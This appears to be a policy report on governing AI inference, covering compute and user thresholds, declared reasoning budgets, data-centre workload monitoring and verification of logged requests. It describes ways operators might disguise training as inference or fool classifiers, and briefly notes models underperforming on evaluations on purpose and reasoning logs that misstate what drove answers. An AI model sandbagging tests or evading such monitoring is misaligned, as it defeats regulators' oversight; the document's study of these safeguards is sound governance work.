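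If the count applied to each customer, those running small models would reach the threshold first. The European Commission lists a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A customer running it on 1,000 H100s at 10% utilisation would exceed that amount in nine days. With a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, which is much more likely to be dangerous, exceeding the training compute would take the same customer 16 years. Cloud providers also may not know how much compute went into training a model, because customers often load their own models onto rented chips.

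Caputo acknowledges two weaknesses in the scheme. It would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what the inference was for. It might also fail if people can get dangerous results without using enough compute to stand out from ordinary customers. The second problem is more serious for any rule based on inference totals, and the per-task figures above suggest that it is likely. Caputo presents the scheme as something that may become necessary if risks rise sharply.

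### Declaring budgets and testing at the maximum

Developers can also treat the inference budget as a setting to disclose and test. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes three additions to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models:

1. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for one call to the model. Auditors would check it against signed API specifications and detailed logs.
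2. Providers would run dangerous-capability tests at the highest budget available in deployment, as well as at lower ones.
3. For high-risk applications, providers would keep full logs of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

These requirements address a weakness in testing before release. A company might test a model with short reasoning, find nothing alarming, and later sell a version that reasons for far longer, so the test results would no longer describe the product. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the training threshold. The model alone scores below the danger level at its standard inference budget. But once it can run code and search the web, it repeatedly maps a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published flaws.

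A budget for each call isn't enough, because an agent can make hundreds of calls per task. In the same example, a limit of 100,000 tokens per call still allows 30 million tokens over 300 calls. A useful declaration would also cover the number of calls, parallel attempts and total running time that the provider permits. Caparelli Piochi observes that the combined inference of agents can far exceed a model's training compute, but this is realistic only across very many tasks. The 30 million tokens in the example take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so it would take about 580,000 such tasks to match the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Caparelli Piochi gives for the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

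The third proposal depends on logs that may be unreliable. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer, and Caparelli Piochi accepts that making it do so is an unsolved research problem. Providers would therefore also have to disclose training methods that make the written reasoning less trustworthy, and any reasoning the model does without writing it out. The proposals are weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can only publish a recommended inference budget and can't control how much others use. They don't cover distilled models, which can gain abilities from a larger model without using extra inference.

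A large developer can afford to test at the maximum budget. A test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt would use 100 billion tokens. This would cost $1 million at the assumed price and take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU threshold. A university group or a small public institute might find this expensive, so they would probably need free or subsidised access to run independent checks.

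It is harder to decide what the maximum should be. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to establish. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could get from the model in a given time. A tester might set one budget for a lone criminal with $10,000 and another for a government with $10 million. Setting budgets this way gives the test a clearer purpose than using the highest setting in a product menu, since an attacker can pay for many separate attempts. But the tester must then guess who the attackers will be and how skilfully they will use the model.

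The evidence behind these proposals is mostly about general ability. Caparelli Piochi cites research in which smaller models with extended reasoning beat models 14 times larger. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also describe a method that raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. None of these results shows how much a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack changes with its inference budget. A regulator would need the same model's scores on such tasks at several budgets to know where the gains begin and whether they level off.

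### Whether thresholds should stay on training

Erben and colleagues would exclude downstream users' inference from the threshold, though they accept that a combined count might be useful in some settings. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Training compute is known before release, and a regulator can then evaluate what the selected models can do.

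One proposal is to raise the current threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, on the grounds that it already covers too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it, although a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Counting lifetime inference compute toward the threshold would bring in still more models, many of them old or weak ones with a lot of users.

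Critics reply that a threshold on training can select the wrong models. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about a third of the compute in the EU threshold, yet the model matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable. Erben and colleagues answer that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, so a capable small model can still be covered.

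That answer depends on the Commission's ability to find such models. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than its status as a presumption suggests, because the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, has too few staff to evaluate every general-purpose model. If more companies reach the frontier by different routes, officials will find it harder to keep an informal list of the models that matter.

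Replacing thresholds with evaluations has its own problems. Erben and colleagues point out that scores change with the wording of a prompt, that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, and that the tested model may differ from the deployed one. The inference budget may also differ between testing and deployment. Goemans and colleagues add that developers can't foresee every system that others will build around a model. Their examples include a complex attack system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. They still want to keep model-based rules, but add rules for the systems, companies and cloud services around the model.

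A declared budget could connect the two approaches without counting anyone's total use. The training threshold would still determine which models need a full evaluation on release. If the provider later raised the permitted budget well above the level it had tested, it would have to repeat the dangerous-capability tests. For models below the threshold, a short declaration of the maximum budget, with test scores at two or three budget levels, would help the AI Office decide which ones to consider for designation. This would be little extra work for a company that already runs such tests.

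## Thresholds based on users, revenue and volume of use

A regulator can also decide which companies to cover based on a service's number of users, the company's revenue or spending, or the number of tokens it processes. The EU and China already use user numbers, and California uses revenue. Companies already keep most of these records, so the figures are easier to get than a count of computing operations. They indicate how widely a company's AI is used, which predicts some harms much better than others.

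### Which harms grow with reach

Suppose a chatbot draws one user in 10,000 into a harmful emotional dependence. A service with 100,000 users would harm 10 people, and one with 100 million would harm 10,000. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers also matters much more if a large part of the electorate uses it. For this reason, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, has a stricter tier for very large services. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the tier is for services whose scale makes them better able to shape public discourse, influence behaviour and amplify systemic risks.

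Wide use of one model can also make many organisations fail together. Goemans and colleagues call this "monoculture", where a few models dominate and a subtle flaw in one of them turns up everywhere. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If their systems fail independently, about ten firms will have a failure each year, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If they all share a model whose flaw causes the failure, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a simultaneous failure would be much harder to recover from. A count of chatbot users could miss this risk entirely, because the firms may run the model inside their own software. The regulator would need to count the businesses that depend on the model.

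User thresholds are much less useful for preventing a catastrophe that one capable person could cause. A provider with more users is more likely to have at least one who is dangerous, but an attacker can choose a small provider with weak safeguards, and the threshold would exempt that provider.

### Users in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists a model's reach among the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

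A model that passes 10,000 business users is presumed to meet one criterion for the extra duties, but the Commission must still decide whether to designate it. The presumption depends on how many business users the model is available to, not how many use it, so on a literal reading a model might meet it on the day a large cloud company adds it to its catalogue. A recital to the EU AI Act allows for thresholds that take into account how many users a model may affect, but the Act's only automatic threshold is still the one for training compute.

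The DSA sets a much firmer threshold: a platform or search engine qualifies for the stricter tier if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services must publish their user numbers regularly, so ChatGPT's growth is on record. Its search feature had 11.2 million monthly EU users in the count to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 (The Decoder, *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*). By October 2025, the latest six-month average was 120.4 million (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*).

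The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, ten months after that report. The user count was undisputed, but as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains, the Commission had to decide whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links legally counts as a search engine. It concluded that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, about 15 months after it first reported a number above the threshold. The service has grown since that first report, to an average of 185.6 million users in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

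These figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They think the chat function might still fall under the new duties as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. The duties don't depend on how much compute the service uses, and they suit harms that grow with reach. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections, public security, minors and users' mental well-being, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data.

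### How uncertain a user count can be

A court case about Stripchat, a pornography site, shows how much a user count can depend on the method. Its owner, Technius, reported 31.8 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put the number at more than 62 million and designated the site in December 2023. Both figures came from the analytics firm Similarweb, but Technius had subtracted 49% for "bounces", visitors who left after seeing one page. The Commission objected that the data already excluded most of them. Similarweb later revised its method and got 37.3 million, below the threshold, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026).

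The EU's General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission has never prescribed a method for counting users, though the DSA allows it to. The court did not consider this a breach of legal certainty. It also held that later corrections could not undo a decision that was sound on the data available at the time. Technius can still appeal on points of law.

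An error of this size matters only for services near the threshold of 45 million users. ChatGPT would be well above it even with half the users OpenAI reports. Whether a smaller AI service passes the threshold could depend on how the company counts people with several devices, people who never log in, and software agents that search on someone's behalf.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China sets much lower thresholds for a narrower group of services. Its interim measures on human-like AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) gives AI companions, virtual partners and AI counselling as typical examples. The rules don't cover customer service, question answering or work assistants unless they involve that kind of interaction.

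In China, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. 100,000 people is about 0.007% of China's population. But the provider must already have submitted an assessment before launch, so reaching either threshold triggers another one. Providers must also submit one after major technical changes or when there may be a risk to national security or the public interest.

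The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). For judging emotional dependence, age and length of use are more informative than the user count. A companion app with 50,000 users who talk to it for four hours a day could do more harm than one with a million users who open it once a week. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. By comparison, breaches of the DSA can cost a company up to 6% of its global turnover, according to CNA's *Stripchat loses legal fight against EU tech label*.

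### Revenue tests in American state laws

California's SB 53 uses revenue to decide which developers of frontier models have the heaviest duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that exceeds the law's training compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers that exceed only the compute threshold must still publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report to the state on risks from using their models internally. Illinois's SB 315 also contains a revenue test.

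The revenue test spares small companies the cost of meeting the full requirements. It is a weak measure of AI use because it counts revenue from any source. Google and Meta would meet the threshold on advertising revenue alone, even if nobody paid for their models. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product would fall below it, however capable its model.

Revenue also depends on contracts between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have different arrangements with cloud companies, so equal use of similar models could add to Anthropic's revenue but not to OpenAI's. Both companies are far above California's $500 million threshold, so this doesn't change their status there, but it could matter for a smaller developer or a higher threshold.

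### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They propose applying frontier AI rules to a company based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than on whether one of its models crossed a training threshold. The duties would then cover the company's conduct as a whole, including its security, research and use of models before release.

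A developer that moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, synthetic data or longer reasoning may change its status under a rule that counts training or inference operations, but its total spending stays about the same. With a spending threshold, the regulator also doesn't need to decide how much inference equals a given amount of training, or which experiments belong to which model. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would have covered OpenAI, which spent about $8 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

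The main objection to a spending threshold is that a company could build a model with dangerous capabilities at low cost, by using better methods or learning from other companies' models, and the threshold would not cover the company until it grew. A threshold on research spending would also not cover companies that only host open-weight models, since they spend their money on serving customers. Counting all spending on AI compute would cover those hosts, but it would also cover companies that use huge numbers of chips to rank posts and advertisements.

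Officials also can't use a company-level rule to determine which of a company's models needs testing. Goemans and colleagues suggest such rules mainly for risks from extra inference and the wide spread of AI. Company-level and model-level rules seem to work best together. Officials can use spending to identify the organisations that need good security and internal controls, and a training threshold or an evaluation to pick out particular models.

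### One heavy customer and many light ones

A count of users gives everyone the same weight, although their use of compute varies enormously. Take a casual user who asks a chatbot 20 questions a month and gets answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 40,000 tokens in total. A company runs 200 software agents around the clock on the same model, each producing 50 tokens per second. In a 30-day month, the agents produce:

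200 × 50 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 26 billion tokens

That equals the output of about 650,000 casual users. At the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the company pays about $260,000 a month, but it might appear as a single registered user. If the 650,000 people were talking to an AI companion, they would be more than six times the number needed to trigger China's active-user rule. If they used a free service, they would add nothing to the provider's sales.

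The user count is still the right measure for dependence or persuasion, since the agents have no emotions or votes. For large-scale automated misuse, such as a hacking campaign, the regulator would need to know how tokens are distributed among customers, which neither the user count nor a provider's total token count would show.

The units also differ in how easily an auditor can check them and how they can mislead:

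| Unit | Evidence an auditor could use | What can inflate it | What can hide or split use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | Customer database | Duplicate, fake and abandoned accounts | One account for a whole organisation; use without logging in |
| Monthly active users | Usage logs, though methods vary | People with several devices; bots | Generous deductions for brief visits; access through other companies' apps |
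| Tokens | Billing records and server logs | Long-winded reasoning; repeated inputs | Omitted reasoning or internal use; several providers |
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Unrelated business | Free services; sales that a partner records |
| Spending on compute | Cloud invoices; power and hardware records | High rental prices; idle chips | Cheap in-house chips; compute that a partner pays for |

Revenue is the easiest to audit, because tax authorities and investors already require accurate accounts. Token counts measure inference more directly, but a token is not a standard unit. Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from one model can easily take 20 times as much compute as a token from another. A token threshold would need separate reporting by model and rules on whether to count inputs, stored text and reasoning that the customer never sees.

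### What a token tax would reveal

Some proposals to tax AI would produce such reports as a by-product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with Axios in May 2025. The government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue companies earned from people's use of AI models. Despite its name, it would tax sales, so companies would have to report their revenue but not their tokens.

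A per-token tax would require a legal definition of a token, meters that tax inspectors could check, and regular returns from every model provider. If it applied only to sales, the returns would leave out free services and inference that developers run for themselves. A tax on computing time could instead apply to whoever operates the chips. That would cover internal use, but the returns wouldn't separate inference from training unless the law required it.

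A safety regulator might not see any of these figures. In the United States, federal law generally forbids the tax authority from sharing returns with other agencies, so the tax law would need a specific exception. Lawmakers who mainly want the information could require companies to report it directly, which would remove the tax incentive to undercount.

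## Monitoring large inference workloads in data centres

Thresholds based on users, revenue or tokens depend on figures that companies report about themselves. Companies that rent out chips keep separate records of how customers use them, for billing and to keep the machines running. A regulator could use these records for metadata monitoring, which tracks how much computing a customer does, when and where, without reading prompts or answers. The records are good evidence of the amount of computing but much weaker evidence of its purpose.

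### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) draws on published privacy policies and interviews with six compute providers to identify what data providers already collect. The simplest record is the bill, which lists which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long, sometimes to the second. Customers can hardly falsify it, because the provider allocates the chips itself.

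A customer's bill for rented chips gives an upper limit on how much computing the customer has done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days has used 720,000 chip-hours. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could have performed at most about 5 × 10^24 operations. If they ran at 10% of their top speed, the total was about 5 × 10^23.

Power draw helps narrow this range, because a busy chip uses far more electricity than an idle one. But power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate its estimates for each type of chip.

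Providers also measure network traffic. Without reading the data, they can record how much moves between servers, when it moves, and how much enters or leaves the data centre. Two servers that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job.

The most detailed readings come from counters inside the chips, which record how busy the processing cores are, how fast data moves to and from memory, and what numerical precision the calculations use. Only some providers collect these readings, and they are hard to get from "bare-metal" rentals, where the customer controls all the software on the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that when several customers share a chip, the software that divides it between them hides low-level readings, so the provider may be unable to tell who used what.

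The surest sign of training would be a change to the model's parameters in memory, since inference leaves them unchanged. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can't currently observe such changes. Providers also don't normally look at a customer's code or data, although *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that governments could require them to look at more than usage records.

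### How training, inference and reinforcement learning differ

| Signal | Pre-training | Inference for users | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | Any number, for as long as the service runs | Often a large fixed block of chips |
| Processor use | High and fairly constant | Rises and falls with demand | Changes between generating answers and training on them |
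| Power | Chips peak together | Servers peak at different times | Probably a mixture |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in a regular pattern | Mostly among the chips that run one copy of the model | Sample answers going one way and updated parameters the other |
| Traffic with the outside | Little | Constant requests and answers | Little, unless the model uses online tools |
| Memory | Parameters change at every step | Parameters stay the same | Both, at different times or on different chips |

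Training and inference differ enough in peak power use to affect how operators build data centres. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%. Training peaked higher because all the chips worked hardest at the same moment.

There seem to be no public measurements of these signals for reinforcement learning on large language models. The entries in that column are therefore predictions, based on how the method alternates between generating attempts, which is inference, and training on them.

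Suppose the model generates 100 answers of equal length and the software trains on the best ten. Under the approximations used earlier, each token takes two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. Generation then takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so inference accounts for 77% of the compute. If the software trains on all 100 answers, inference's share falls to 25%. Even then, generation could take most of the chips' time, because they run further below their top speed when they produce one token at a time. If they ran at 10% of top speed for generation and 40% for training, generation would take 57% of the time.

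If a job mixes training and inference, monitoring software that must choose one label could label it differently from minute to minute or chip to chip. A large block of chips that runs inference without any user traffic is probably doing internal work. That work could be reinforcement learning, but it could also be safety testing or software agents writing the developer's code.

### How accurately software can classify workloads

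Workload classification means inferring from these signals what kind of computation is running, usually with software trained on labelled examples. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. It describes the method as ready for cloud services with cooperative customers, but notes that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate attempts to disguise workloads.

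The 95% figure comes from a classifier that had to tell different designs of neural network apart, so it is no evidence that software can separate training from inference, or AI from other computing. The taxonomy took the figure from Heim and colleagues, who cite *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022). *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 3,430 labelled jobs, all of them training jobs. They come from a cluster of Nvidia V100 chips, which were already old at the time.

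In their own tests, Tang and colleagues got up to 93% using a minute of readings from the middle of each job, but at most 83% using the first minute, when many jobs are still loading data. Only about a tenth of the jobs trained language models, and those models were small by today's standards.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether measurements of electric current can distinguish AI training, inference and non-AI computing, a distinction that matters to regulators. The researchers measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. A classifier separated the three categories with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates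 the model's parameters.

In the same study, researchers also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which produced another 680 traces. They trained an improved detector on some of the disguises and tested it on one it had not seen. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four disguises. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that software can collect from the chip. Its data include 59 training workloads disguised as inference or non-AI work, 34 ordinary training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others.

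Researchers have begun to fill the gap that Ansari described in April 2026, but their tests cover only the ways of disguising training that they thought of. Someone with a strong reason to hide training may find others. Heim and colleagues expect that disguising a workload will make it less efficient, which could be a serious deterrent when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars.

A single chip in a laboratory is much easier to classify than a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes measuring an entire site's power use from outside. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use has a rhythm, and the detector tracks that rhythm as it slowly drifts. The researchers had no real measurements and tested the method on simulated data. Their simulated data centre has one dominant workload, either training or inference, with smaller training jobs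 in the background.

Real sites may run a wider mix of jobs. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre where inference gets priority and other jobs use whatever chips are left. As its title indicates, this mix smooths total power demand, which would probably make the rhythm of any one training job harder to detect.

Small error rates also matter when monitoring runs all day. A chip produces 17,280 five-second traces in 24 hours, so a classifier that mislabelled 3% would make about 520 mistakes. Averaging over the day would remove most random mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the classifier consistently mistook one unusual inference system for training. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. They suggest asking large customers to declare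 what they will run, checking the declarations automatically, and having staff follow up on unclear cases.

### Compute providers as intermediaries

That procedure is part of a broader proposal to give compute providers some of the duties that banks have in preventing money laundering. In the scheme Heim and colleagues set out, providers have four roles:

- As securers, they protect models and data from theft.
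- As record-keepers, they store information that links computing to real customers and helps investigators after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check who the customers are and whether their use matches what they declared.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off access when a customer breaks the rules.

The proposal focuses on the few companies that can build or run the most advanced models. Record-keeping needs little new technology, and providers can already close a customer's account. But they can't identify and stop a specific model without seeing the customer's code or data.

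The four roles fit a large training run well because it has one customer and a planned size, which the compute provider can compare with the bill. Inference is different because the provider usually can't see individual requests. If an AI company rents 5,000 chips to run a chatbot, the provider sees one large customer that uses the chips day and night. Only the AI company knows that a million people are using the chatbot and which of them sent a particular request.

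| Role | One long training run | A service that handles millions of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects a model at one or a few sites | Protects many copies for as long as the service runs |
| Record-keeper | Logs the customer, chips and time | Logs the total, while the model provider links requests to accounts |
| Verifier | Compares the run with the declared plan | Checks the total and type of work, but can't tell which model is running |
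| Enforcer | Stops the run | Can cut off the whole service, but needs the model provider to stop one user |

Enforcement changes the most when oversight moves from training to inference. Stopping an unauthorised training run mainly affects the developer, but shutting down the chips that run a chatbot because of one criminal would cut off everyone else who uses it, possibly including hospitals and schools. For most misuse, the compute provider would have to warn the model provider and rely on it to act. A cloud company that itself hosts a model holds both the compute provider's and the model provider's records, so it could investigate and act alone.

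The scheme is weakest where the AI developer owns its chips or has close financial ties to the company that does. Both sides then gain from rapid AI progress, and Heim and colleagues warn that they may collude to submit false reports. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and letting regulators inspect the sites. Technical proof of what the chips ran could also reduce the need to trust the owner.

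### Looking for misuse in unusual patterns of use

Goemans and colleagues consider whether a cloud company could spot dangerous use from a sudden rise in inference. This could work for tasks that attract criminals and benefit greatly from large amounts of inference. Their example is searching software for security flaws. However, they doubt that the amount of inference such misuse needs is unusual enough to stand out, or that it will remain so.

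The doubt seems justified, given the figures in the previous section. A company with 200 software agents running around the clock used 26 billion tokens a month. An attacker who used 500 million tokens would use only 2% as much. This might still stand out as a jump in a small account's usage, but a start-up that had just launched a product would show a similar jump.

Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining signals. A classifier first flags content that may be dangerous, and the provider checks whether the account's inference use has also spiked. If the activity fits the legitimate work of a verified customer, the provider does not inspect the logs. Otherwise, the two signals together could justify inspecting selected logs, if the provider can protect privacy while doing so.

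An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers. The classifier flags nine of the attackers but also flags 1% of the innocent accounts, or about 10,000. If 2% of innocent accounts have a spike that month, and spikes are unrelated to flags, about 200 of the flagged innocent accounts also have a spike. If identity checks clear 90% of those, staff inspect the logs of the other 20. If half of the flagged attackers also have a spike and none of them passes the identity check, staff find four or five of the ten attackers. Roughly one inspection in five finds an attacker, compared with one in a thousand if staff inspected every flagged account.

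The example assumes the signals are more independent than they are likely to be. Security researchers write about attacks and also use a lot of inference, so many of them would trigger both signals. Telling them apart from attackers would then depend mostly on the identity check, which would fail if an attacker passed as a security firm. Requiring several signals also misses more attackers. In the example, the spike requirement alone excludes about half of the flagged attackers.

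The proposal is easiest to apply when the cloud company hosts the model and can run a classifier on the requests. For customers who run their own models on rented chips, Goemans and colleagues think checking content might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the chips' owner even during processing. They also question whether monitoring on this scale would be legal or commercially viable, and say that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud-level governance is feasible.

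### How ready the tools are

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are based on academic work and documents from four vendors. Where these sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari also considers three levels of attacker capability and four attacker roles: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, a user, or someone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it.

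Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. But a mechanism can get the top rating because the basic technology exists, even if nobody has made it reliable enough for a regulator. In the earlier hardware taxonomy, for example, billing records got the top rating because providers already keep them, although each provider's records cover only its own customers and miss privately owned chips.

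In Ansari's analysis of attackers, this readiness held only when the deployer was cooperative and users had low or medium capability. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself. Such a state could control the data centre, its staff and the records an inspector would want to see. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model, but controls outside the model, such as closing an account, can still work if the model runs on someone else's platform.

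One person made all 20 ratings. A second rater independently checked seven and agreed on five. On the other two, both verification mechanisms, the second rater was more cautious by one step. Kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when weighted to treat one-step differences as minor disagreements and 0.53 when unweighted. With only seven mechanisms, either figure could easily have been quite different, and the taxonomy includes a warning against reading much into them. The count of 15 is therefore best treated as one researcher's informed estimate of which technologies exist, and it applies only to models served by large commercial providers.

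## Proving to an outside party what a data centre has run

A provider's own records are useful to a regulator who trusts the provider, but much less useful to one who suspects a company of secretly training a model, or to a government checking a rival's promises, because the data centre's operator controls the machines that produce them. The operator also has good reasons not to give outsiders full access, since a competitor could copy the model's parameters and customers expect their conversations to stay private. The outside party, or verifier, therefore needs evidence that the operator can't fake and that reveals almost nothing beyond what is being checked.

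Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared models produce the declared outputs?
- Do those models follow the rules, for example by passing a required safety test?
- Did known data centres also do work that nobody declared?
- Are there data centres that nobody declared?

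For a site declared for inference, the verifier has to find out whether the declared model produced the logged answers and whether the chips had spare time for training.

### Re-running a sample of requests

The most direct check is to run some of the logged requests again. For each request, the operator stores the prompt, the answer, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. It also gives the verifier a hash of each record, a short code computed from the contents. Any change to the record changes the hash, so the operator can't rewrite the log later. The check then has four steps:

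1. The verifier picks hashes at random.
2. The operator sends the matching records and the model's parameters to a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected.
3. The cluster confirms that the records match their hashes, feeds each prompt and answer through the model, and tests whether the model would have chosen the same tokens.
4. The cluster releases only a verdict.

The cluster can process a finished answer all at once, which is faster than generating it token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the speed-up at 3 to 5 times, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts it at 3 to 10. Even without this speed-up, re-running answers takes little compute. One chip could re-run 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 25 minutes at 2,000 tokens per second, the speed that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting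 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume for chips of the H100's generation. Building a cluster that both sides trust is the hard part, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it "a tall order".

The verifier doesn't need to check many records. If a fraction *f* of them is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. So:

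chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| False records | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge service needs no more checks than a small one.

Checking a random sample of logged requests works well against large-scale cheating. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model on 1,000 of them and fills the gap in its log with invented requests. Training commonly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that peak, the 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier samples requests in proportion to the compute they supposedly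 used, about 1% of the sample will be invented, and 300 checks will probably expose the operator. But sampling is nearly useless for finding one forbidden request among a billion, since even 3 million checks would have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

Sampling also fails if the operator serves real requests faster than it admits and trains a model in the time it saves, because all its records are still true. To rule this out, the verifier needs what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms that too few chip-hours remain after the declared work for a violation. That requires a good estimate of how fast the chips could have done the declared work, and Baker and colleagues list making this estimate as an unsolved research problem.

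### Why honest answers don't match exactly

Re-running a request often gives a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. In a language model, the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is processing.

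Usually the difference is too small to matter. But when two possible next tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different answers.

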